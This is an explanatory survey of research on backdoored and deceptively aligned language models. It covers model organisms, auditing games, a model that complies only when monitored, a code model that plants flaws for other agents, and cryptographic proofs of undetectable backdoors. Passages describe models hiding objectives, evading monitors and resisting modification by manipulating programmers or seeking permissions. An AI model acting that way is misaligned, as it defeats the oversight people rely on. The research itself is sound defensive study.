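In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment, and colleagues at Anthropic posted *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. It proposed creating language models with known forms of misalignment and experimenting on them, much as biologists breed fruit flies and mice with a known defect in order to study it.

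Researchers deliberately made models deceptive because nobody had a clear case of deceptive alignment, even a toy one. Waiting for one might not help, because a model that deceives well passes the tests meant to catch it. When researchers already know that a model is deceptive, they can check whether a given method of oversight catches the deception, or whether further training removes it.

Researchers divided the danger into parts, including a misaligned goal, deception, and situational awareness (a model knowing that it is a model and whether it is in training). The plan was to demonstrate each part separately with a lot of help, then gradually withdraw the help. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* sets out four degrees of realism. At the lowest, a model can do the bad thing when someone trains or instructs it to. At the second, the behaviour emerges in conditions that favour it; at the third,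 in ordinary training; and at the highest, even though developers trained against it. A model with a planted backdoor is at the lowest degree.

One of the proposed experiments resembles a backdoor in form. The researchers instruct a model to pursue an unpleasant goal and label each conversation as training or deployment. They then train it to be helpful and harmless in conversations labeled as training, and see whether it returns to the goal when the label changes. The label works as a trigger, but the model is supposed to use it to reason about when to behave. A reader pointed out that the goal should extend beyond a single conversation, since otherwise the model has no reason to behave well now in order to pursue the goal later, and one of the researchers agreed.

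Another reader, in the discussion under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, doubted that experiments with any such help reveal much about what a model would do without it. A commenter who defended the idea replied that the amount of help is itself a measurement. If a model learns policy A by default and researchers have to give a lot of help to make it learn policy B, then training favours A, and the amount of help indicates by how much. That is a good reason to record how much help each experiment used, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about a single demonstration at the lowest degree of realism, which provides only one point on the scale.

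Hubinger and colleagues also hoped to find evidence strong enough to unite scientists, as evidence of damage to the ozone layer once had, and so persuade governments and AI companies to agree to costly precautions such as a pause in building larger models. A commenter noted that this second purpose can conflict with the first, because frightening demonstrations may be easier to make than informative ones.

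### Known answers, uncertain motives

The most useful thing alignment research took from security was the practice of testing detectors on models whose flaws were already known. Judging a detector requires the share of bad models it flags and the share of good ones it flags by mistake, and researchers cannot calculate either without knowing which models are bad. TrojAI's testers and the organisers of the 2022 contest knew because they had trained the networks themselves. Alignment researchers needed planted flaws even more, because they had no undisputed natural cases of misalignment.

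Planting means something different in the two fields, however. A TrojAI tester who poisons a network does more or less what a real attacker would do. An alignment researcher who plants a deceptive motive uses a deliberate method to imitate an accident that nobody had observed. The exercise could still be informative, but researchers have to argue that a planted motive resembles an accidental one.

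Researchers are also less certain what they have planted when it is a motive. A tester can confirm the road-sign network's rule by putting the sticker on a thousand signs. With an assistant, the researcher knows what she trained for but has to find out what the model learned. Lamerton and Roger, for example, tried to plant loyalty to a politician and got something narrower. Hubinger and colleagues suggested giving the model a private scratchpad or tool and never letting what it writes there affect its training score. Training would then give the model no incentive to make its notes look innocent, and the researchers could read them.

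Triggers also changed. A yellow sticker means nothing to a network beyond what the attacker taught it, but a model can infer something about its situation from a sign that training has ended. Many detectors in the 2022 contest searched for a small patch that would push any image towards one particular label. That method doesn't directly apply to an assistant, because there is no short list of labels to try and the trigger may be evidence that the model has been released rather than a patch.

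The move to assistants also depended on which models were available. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could begin working on large language models when Meta released the LLaMA weights to researchers in February 2023. Hubinger and colleagues thought 2023 was the right time because GPT-4 and Claude could explain deceptive alignment fairly well and older models mostly couldn't. A commenter objected that a person can describe good research without being able to do it, and Hubinger's group agreed that explanation is only weak evidence of ability.

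When there was no attacker to defend against, many of the security researchers' methods, such as vetting suppliers and controlling access to the weights, were no longer relevant. Inspecting the finished model was still useful, and so were contests in which some people hide something in a model and others look for it. By 2025 alignment researchers were running these contests as "auditing games", in which some people give a model a hidden objective and others try to find out what it is.

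Researchers in both fields had to answer the criticism that they were creating the danger they feared. Mazeika and colleagues replied that they had put the hard-to-detect backdoors only in toy networks. Hubinger and colleagues replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and that even the best of them failed tests of whether they could replicate on their own. This second reply gets weaker with each generation of models, which is one reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for doing the work early.

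### The attacker comes back

Research on secret loyalties has led alignment researchers to consider human attackers again. Kwon and colleagues still study a capable assistant with a hidden motive, but the motive now serves a beneficiary. It therefore matters again who could reach the training data, a question alignment researchers had little reason to ask while they considered only accidental misalignment.

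Security research has also borrowed vocabulary from alignment. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) present a new backdoor and call the model carrying it a "model organism", citing the 2023 proposal. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write secure code when it appears to be working alone, and to add one security flaw when the prompt suggests that its code will go to other AI agents. On programming tasks that were new to the model, it added a flaw in none of 108 attempts when it appeared to be working alone. It added one almost every time when the prompt suggested other agents would receive the code, and in 105 of 108 attempts even when the prompt also promised that a person would review it. The model added no flaws when the prompt was full of multi-agent jargon but described a model working alone, so the jargon itself wasn't the trigger.

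Wang and Mannby also borrowed the audit. An AI auditor read samples of a model's output, without knowing which model had written them, and judged whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on a clean one, so that answer barely distinguished the two. But it correctly named the trigger in nine of the ten runs on the backdoored model, and never named it for the clean one. The auditor could compare the model's behavior in both situations because Wang and Mannby had included outputs from each in the sample. An auditor who hadn't thought to vary that condition couldn't have made the comparison.

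The researchers describe a threat in which "an adversary (or a potentially emergent training dynamic)" installs the policy. Their experiment supports only the adversary case, because they trained the behaviour in. They claim only that it can be taught, not that it would arise naturally. They also described the other agents in the model's prompt and never placed the model among real ones.

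## Can backdoored models stand in for deceptively aligned ones?

Nobody has an undisputed example of a deceptively aligned model, so researchers often test their defences on backdoored models instead. How much they learn this way depends on whether the two kinds of model are alike in the ways that matter to the defence.

### The case for the comparison

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, set out the likeness in 2024. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches the parts of the two problems like this:

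| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original, unmodified model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

A robustly aligned model keeps behaving well after it leaves its training environment. A deceptively aligned model would stop cooperating when it received a defection trigger, an input with some clue that the model is no longer in training. The two models look alike on ordinary inputs, as the honest and backdoored road-sign networks did.

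Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, had already argued in 2023 that backdoors and deceptive alignment are nearly the same problem for someone debugging a finished model. Defining deceptive alignment by a model's aims is useful while developers are building the model, because they can try to avoid training those aims into it. Once the model exists, they have to find a fault that appears only on inputs they are unlikely to try and that probably involves a fair amount of structure inside the network. Backdoors fit this description, as do some faults that involve neither an attacker nor deception. Casper concluded that alignment researchers should build on existing work on detecting, reconstructing and removing backdoors.

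His argument works well even for Christiano's model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. No tester can supply the factors, but a tester might be able to alter the network's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen them. The method is the same whether an attacker taught the model to wait or the model worked out for itself that it should.

A January 2024 study from Anthropic also cast doubt on safety training, a common remedy. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, it showed that planted backdoors can persist through such training.

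### Three conditions for deceptive alignment

According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced the term, a model can be deceptively aligned only if it meets three conditions:

1. It has an objective that extends across parameter updates, so that it matters to the model what happens after training has changed its weights.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for doing well on some objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
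3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself.

Hubinger and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is for a robot to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after the first and second. If it goes to B in either of those runs, training will permanently replace its goal with reaching A. The table shows how many visits to B the robot expects from each plan. The first row is their example, and the others remove one condition at a time.

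| Situation | Go to B from the start | Go to A until training ends, then B |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1 | 3 |
| The robot's goal covers only the current run | 1 | 0 |
| The robot doesn't know that training will change it | 5 | 3 |
| Training never ends | 1 | 0 |

The robot gains by pretending only in the first row. In that row, it does better by waiting whenever more than one run follows the end of training, and a commercial model is used for far longer than this robot.

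The road-sign network meets none of the conditions. It has no objective, no model of its training, and no representation of a threat, so it can't expect one to go away.

A backdoored language model is a less clear case, because its training data includes a lot of text about how developers train models, and it may be able to explain deceptive alignment. But the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned didn't need that knowledge to issue their download command. A model meets the second condition in a relevant sense only if its good behaviour depends on its knowledge of training.

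An attacker could try to plant a goal instead of a fixed response, but even then the model may not hold a stable objective. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a narrow subject contradict themselves across repeated samples, and concludes that many common model organisms are broken. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note, reports that almost every model organism scored well below the model it came from on a 0-to-1 scale of preference coherence. One commenter thought most of the note's evidence of damage was weak, but allowed that this measure might point to a real problem. If it does, many models with planted behavior lack the lasting objective that the first condition requires.

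### Where the two kinds of model differ

ARC considers the main difference to be that a deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training, with no adversary involved. Treating it as a backdoored model therefore means treating the training process as the attacker. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2024) called this a worst-case assumption about training.

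A planted backdoor could be harder to find than a natural one, because a human attacker can keep adjusting it until it passes the developer's tests. But a deceptively aligned model would have kept its goal through all the developer's training, and a backdoor that a researcher adds to a finished model has not been through anything comparable. In ARC's theoretical work, an attacker with no restrictions always wins, so a theorist has to restrict the attacker, and any particular restriction may not describe training realistically.

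The triggers differ too. The sticker was a fixed pattern that the contractor chose, and a defender who recovered it could put it on test images or train the response away. A deceptive model would act on its own judgement of whether it was still in training, so training it to behave well when it sees one clue might leave its response to the others unchanged. ARC found that one of its theoretical defences depends on the trigger being picked at random, so it thinks that defence is unlikely to work against deceptive alignment.

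Most work on backdoors also assumes that the model misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. A treacherous turn could be gradual, which Casper accepted as a real difference. Suppose a deceptive model runs a company's servers and asks for slightly wider permissions every month. No single request would look like the attacker's output, so it would be unclear what to count when measuring an attack success rate. Casper suggested that researchers study backdoors with subtle effects.

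A deceptive model would also have a reason to hide. Hubinger and his co-authors use "defection" for the point at which such a model stops pursuing the training objective and starts pursuing its own. They warn that before then, it might exploit weaknesses in the software it runs on, or manipulate its programmers, to remove the threat of modification. The road-sign network does nothing to protect its backdoor from inspection.

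Researchers can train some concealment into a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. But a model may learn to deny a behaviour when asked without learning a reason to hide it, and it may do nothing to conceal the behaviour from an inspector who uses another method.

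### Traces that planting leaves behind

Researchers usually plant a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which means further training on examples that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this marks a model in ways that have little to do with the behaviour itself. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it reads. For each of the first five token positions $j$ they calculated the average difference

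$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation at position $j$ of passage $x$, measured halfway through the network.

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. Fine-tuning on number sequences had given one of the models a preference for cats. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". They then had an AI agent try to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned, and a second AI system graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

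| What the agent could use | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the network can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even when the text is about something else. Removing the trace improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models where they tested this, which supports the explanation.

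Training a model for general conversation left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though in some models it also weakened the planted behaviour. A model that became deceptive over a long and varied training run would therefore probably lack these traces. A model whose poison was scattered through pre-training might lack them too, so a detector relying on them could miss both real attacks and deception that arose naturally.

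None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, but in the discussion under Arcadia Alignment's note, an independent research team reported that backdoored models also leak what their makers trained them on. The note describes a leak in some of the AuditBench models, whose makers had trained them on invented documents about a fictional AI system and the laboratory that built it. Of 18,584 outputs from one group of these models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional names. When someone asked one model what had inspired an author to write a book, it named the fictional system. One of the makers of AuditBench replied that their main results came from a different family of models. Sheshadri and colleagues had themselves found that models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

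Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The models scored 85.7% as well as the original model on a conversation test, and 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so when an auditor asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reasons.

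Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with direct preference optimisation, which did less damage. They then tried nine tools for discovering the rules. One of these, the logit lens, translates a network's activations into words. Its results improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also did better on models that scored higher on general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Both results are correlations, and the models are much smaller than commercial ones.

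The second collection came from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven different ways. They closely matched how often the versions of each quirk appeared, so that none would be easier to find merely because the model showed it more. The tools' success still depended heavily on the planting method, and few patterns held across quirks and tools. One of the more consistent results was that a quirk was often harder to find if the researchers had built it into the model's ordinary later training instead of adding it afterwards. This method was meant to approximate training data that was naturally consistent with the quirk, so the result is some evidence that natural flaws are harder to find than most planted ones. However, the quirks were still planted, and a model has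 no reason to hide a preference for Italian food.

### Flaws that nobody demonstrated

A model organism comes closer to natural deception if its makers never show it the deceptive behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on demonstrations of scheming can't show whether scheming would arise in realistic training. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to have traits that they thought ordinary training could plausibly produce. The model aimed to give as much help as possible to all users over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how monitoring works. The training data for these traits contained no examples of the model behaving differently when watched.

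They then used reinforcement learning on three tasks in which a company rule made the model less helpful. In one, it was a sales agent that had to push a paid plan, although the free plan always suited the customer. The reward covered task quality and compliance with the rule, and a monitor was present in every training episode. Always complying and complying only when watched therefore earned the same reward. The researchers measured the gap between the two conditions, which they call the oversight flip:

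$$\text{flip} = \Pr[\text{comply} \mid \text{monitored}] - \Pr[\text{comply} \mid \text{unmonitored}]$$

The average flip rose from between 1 and 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning to between 43 and 95 afterwards, depending on the task. The finished model behaves rather like a backdoored one whose trigger is the absence of a monitor, though nobody had taught it that rule.

The experiment shows that training can turn a suitable motive into a deceptive habit without rewarding deception, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the motive. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without the planted traits showed no such behaviour in two of the tasks. It showed some in the third, which the researchers attribute to following the policy and not to reasoning about oversight. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. They also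 worded the requests to elicit as much scheming-like reasoning as possible before reinforcement learning began, and the company's policy document stated that breaking the rule could halt the model's deployment.

The model comes much closer to meeting the three conditions than a typical backdoored model does. Its goal extends beyond the current task, and the threat ends when monitoring ends. But the published example of its reasoning is about being taken out of service and doesn't mention training changing its goals, so it only loosely meets the condition about understanding its training. The behavior carried over between the three tasks but not to a separate test of scheming for self-preservation. One other model showed the full result and another showed part of it, but Nvidia's Nemotron models didn't show it.

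Dubiński and colleagues provide evidence for Casper's side. They found that ordinary ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, including later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless conversations, could appear to succeed while leaving misalignment in a "latent, backdoor-like form". In the right context, the repaired models were as broadly misaligned as unrepaired ones. A method for finding unknown triggers might therefore catch this kind of flaw, though the result doesn't suggest that the models were hiding anything.

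He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, explicitly use a backdoor-like model as a test case for flaws that no attacker caused. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to choose a wrong answer when the question contained a hint pointing to it, which exaggerated a flaw the model already had. Of the questions it could answer correctly without a hint, the original model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 26.1%, and the trained model did so on 70.3%.

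Their new method for suppressing bad behaviour had its clearest advantage on a model that had learned broad misalignment from insecure code and had no specific trigger. On a small Qwen model with the hint trigger, simple fine-tuning on correct answers held up better when a large amount of further training encouraged the bad behaviour again. Since the better defence varied between models with planted flaws, the ranking may not hold for a model without one.

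### What a test on a planted backdoor tells us

Suppose a defence fails on a planted backdoor. The usual conclusion is that we should doubt it would work against a deceptive model, while a defence that succeeds has only passed an easier test. This reasoning rests on an assumption:

$$\text{works on the deceptive model} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{works on the planted backdoor}$$

If the assumption is true, a defence that fails on the backdoor must also fail on the deceptive model, but success on the backdoor doesn't show that the defence would work on the deceptive model. The assumption is often reasonable, because a deceptive model would have a rare trigger, as the backdoored model does, and also a motive to hide.

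Some researchers want to test defences on planted models and conclude that they would also work on real ones. Francis Rhys Ward's *three types of model organism* (2026) describes "worst-case" model organisms, whose makers try to make them harder to deal with than any real case. If the makers succeed, that conclusion should hold. One reader objected that merely hoping they have succeeded is a bad way to think about security, and the reply was that the makers should have good reason to believe they have. Another reader thought that model organisms can prove that a kind of failure exists but never that it is absent.

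Worst-case models can be valuable, but it is hard to know that one has been built. Ward gives the example of AuditBench, where some models mentioned their fictional training documents unprompted. An audit of such a model might succeed only because of this leak, which a naturally deceptive model wouldn't have. Anyone building a worst-case model would have to check for every such clue that a defence could exploit.

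A defence can also fail on a planted backdoor and still be useful against deception, because some defences target the model's motive. For example, a developer might change the training tasks so that they no longer reward planning across episodes, which could stop a model from developing an objective that extends across updates. This would not help with the road-sign network, which never had an objective, so failing there would not show whether the defence works against deception.

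Reading a model's written reasoning is another such defence. In Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, 92% to 100% of the cases where the finished model complied under monitoring included reasoning about oversight as a means to its goal. A monitor that read this reasoning would have plenty of evidence. A backdoor that makes a model produce a command may involve no reasoning, in which case the same monitor would miss it. Similarly, a tool that looks for the structure Casper expects inside a deceptive model could miss the Lazarus backdoor, which changed only seven neurons in one layer.

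A defence can also fail because planting the behaviour has damaged the model's other abilities. An auditor will learn little from questioning a model that can no longer hold a normal conversation, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the logit lens also works less well on such a model. When a tool fails, researchers should repeat the test on a model that has the same planted behaviour but keeps its other abilities.

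Finally, an attacker may be able to hide a backdoor better than any training process is likely to hide deceptive alignment. ARC proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any defender with realistic computing power. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such precise concealment, but warns that a less exact kind is plausible because trained networks are so hard to understand.

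The attacker's method also depends on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the backdoor. Hilton therefore suggests that developers examine the training data, and the model as it trains, to see when a backdoor appears. A developer worried that its own model has become deceptive can do this, but someone who downloads a stranger's weights can't, so a defence that fails for the downloader may still work for the developer.

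## Can a planted behaviour be made impossible to detect?

Several proofs since 2022, including one by ARC, show that under widely trusted cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any defender with realistic computing power. Each proof covers one type of model, one way of planting the backdoor and one way of looking for it, so it matters which of them applies to a given model.

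### A lock in the loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

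One of their methods uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key can sign any message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a reasonable time. The backdoored classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the company's answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. This resembles Christiano's model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, except that here somebody already has the secret.

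If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it can't tell this classifier from one without the backdoor. Even with the weights, it couldn't find an application on which their decisions would differ. But it might see from the weights that the classifier checks signatures, because the method doesn't hide the check.

A separate method does withstand a full inspection of the weights, though summaries of the paper, including ARC's, sometimes run the two together. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. If $h$ is an honestly trained network and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, then every efficient test $T$ satisfies

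$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

where $T$ may read all the weights and the training data, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem size $n$ grows. A test that did better would also solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard.

This second backdoor is less useful to the company than it sounds. The company triggers it by adding the key to an application, so anyone who sees the application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), also reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well. The backdoor therefore gives the company no power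 that others lack, even though the tampering is undetectable.

The bank might hope to remove a backdoor by training the network a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. However, the bank should be suspicious of a network that training doesn't change.

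### Hiding from unlimited computation

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the tampering with random numbers to deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor also works differently, in that the trainer holds a secret vector $z$, and adding $z$ to any input changes the input greatly but barely changes the output. An attacker could use this to produce false matches in a system that compares images.

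The tampered weights are statistically almost the same as honest ones, so even unlimited computation is little help in telling them apart. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, no test can beat guessing by more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An inspector with unlimited time could find a vector like $z$, but this wouldn't prove tampering, because honest networks of this type contain such vectors too. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing where one is, like the dishonest contractor in the example of two road-sign networks with identical weights.

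The guarantee is strong only when the compression is severe. In the paper's demonstration, on small pictures of clothes, the first layer turns 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, and $\sqrt{256/784}$ is 0.57, so the guarantee is very weak. The paper leaves the exact figure for networks of this size to future work. It also mentions two papers from May 2026 that plant backdoors in more practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees or only experimental evidence that the backdoors are hard to detect.

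### Checking each input as it arrives

These proofs concern a defender who examines a model without knowing the trigger. A defender can instead check each input when the model receives it. The attacker has to submit the trigger to use the backdoor, so the defender only has to judge each input the model receives instead of searching through every possible input.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a defence of this sort for their own backdoors. The bank runs the classifier on several copies of each application, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so small changes to an application no longer make much difference. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding enough noise to stop it may ruin the classifier's accuracy.

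A defender may not need to recognise the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of sums. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks for the sum of the two results. The user never asks the program for $x+y$ directly. Each of the three requests is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right.

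They prove that similar methods remove backdoors when the true answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree. This assumption is about the task, not the model, so an attacker can't make it false by tampering with the model. But nobody knows of a simple rule that gives the right answers to chatbot questions. They call their results preliminary evidence for real models.

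### The detection game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind ARC's comparison of backdoors with deceptive alignment, treats the checking of inputs as a game. The models in the game are functions that output 0 or 1, all from a known class $\mathcal F$, such as all networks of a given design.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
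2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ supplies the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It has to differ from $f$ on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs:
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a fresh random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger. The defender can read the function in full and see its answers on as many random inputs as needed.
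5. The defender says whether the input is ordinary or a trigger.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The random draw in step 2 gives the defender a chance to do better. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also commit to $f$ before the draw. Otherwise he could start from a function that already behaved oddly at $x^*$ and make $f^*$ by removing the oddity.

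### What a defender with unlimited computation can do

The paper's first main theorem is that, with unlimited computation, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take the rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least $t$". For a single number, some rule answers 1 and another answers 0. For two numbers, no rule answers 1 on the smaller and 0 on the larger, so the class has VC dimension 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights. Writing it as $d$, the best confidence the defender can reach is

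$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor.

The defender can't do better because the attacker can choose $\mathcal D$ to consist of $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, then flip the answer on only one of them, the trigger. The defender can't infer the correct answer on the trigger from the answers on the other inputs.

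When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender wins by retraining. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a random sample of ordinary inputs, trains a new copy on them, and runs the copy on the input in question. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the copies and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. The copies usually match the original function because few of their training samples include an input on which the backdoor changes the output.

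With $m$ samples, the chance that a copy sees at least one such input is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 10,000 samples this gives:

| Share of inputs on which the functions differ ($\varepsilon$) | Chance that a copy sees one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | practically 100% |

At a rate of one in a million, the backdoor contaminates about one copy in a hundred, and the clean copies outvote the contaminated ones. The vote helps little at a rate of 1%, because every copy then learns from contaminated answers.

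Smaller samples are less likely to be contaminated but make worse copies. With $m$ samples, the learning method in the proof has an error rate of at most about $d/m$, so with a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 samples, a copy could be wrong on 10% of inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore use about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ samples. For $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, that is 200,000 samples, which gives each copy an error rate of at most about 0.5% and an 18% chance of contamination. Each copy has its own sample, so voting can correct the errors of contaminated copies, and with enough copies the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. The defence needs a sample size well above $d$ and no greater than about $1/\varepsilon$, which is possible only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

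### What an efficient defender can't do

The exact version of this defence takes exponential time, so it is practical only for tiny problems. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, the defender can use it to train the copies and still win.

Defence sometimes takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input to reach its output. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them must come at the end of a long series of tests. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if the series was unusually long. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function reached its output.

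Their second main theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations and about as expressive as neural networks. It assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that someone can efficiently scramble a circuit so that its inner workings give nothing away beyond its behaviour. In that case an attacker can make two circuits that differ only on the trigger, and for any polynomial $p$, every efficient defender satisfies

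$$\Pr[\text{defender wins}] < \frac12+\frac1{p(n)}$$

once $n$, the length of the input, is large enough. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always win against the same attacker, because $\varepsilon$ is only $2^{-n}$. Retraining fails in practice because the circuits' answers look random, and no efficient method can learn them from examples.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They acknowledge that these models may be contrived.

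### Why poisoned data can't hide a backdoor this well

An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position than the attackers above, who control the random numbers, the weights or the function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. If training installs the backdoor, then the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it either.

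Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. In one version of the test, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. In the other, the rule depended on a sum of all sixteen numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

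| Secret rule | Attacker's model follows it on new inputs | Defender recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 91% | 91% |
| Weighted sum | 51% | 48% |

Under the weighted sum, the attacker's model separated triggers from other inputs in its training data 85% of the time, so it had memorised examples without learning the rule. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The theorem helps only a defender who already has labelled triggers, which are usually hard to get. A company might collect some after an attack but may have none before it, and Kaneko accepts that obtaining representative examples remains a barrier. The theorem shows that a backdoor's rule can be recovered once its triggers are known, but it doesn't address how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

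The results differ mainly in what the attacker controls:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What an efficient defender without the key can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Find an input that triggers the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in a network with one hidden layer | Tell it from an honest network, given all the weights |
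| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer of some deep networks | The same, apart from a small advantage, even with unlimited computation |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of function | Recognise the trigger when it arrives |
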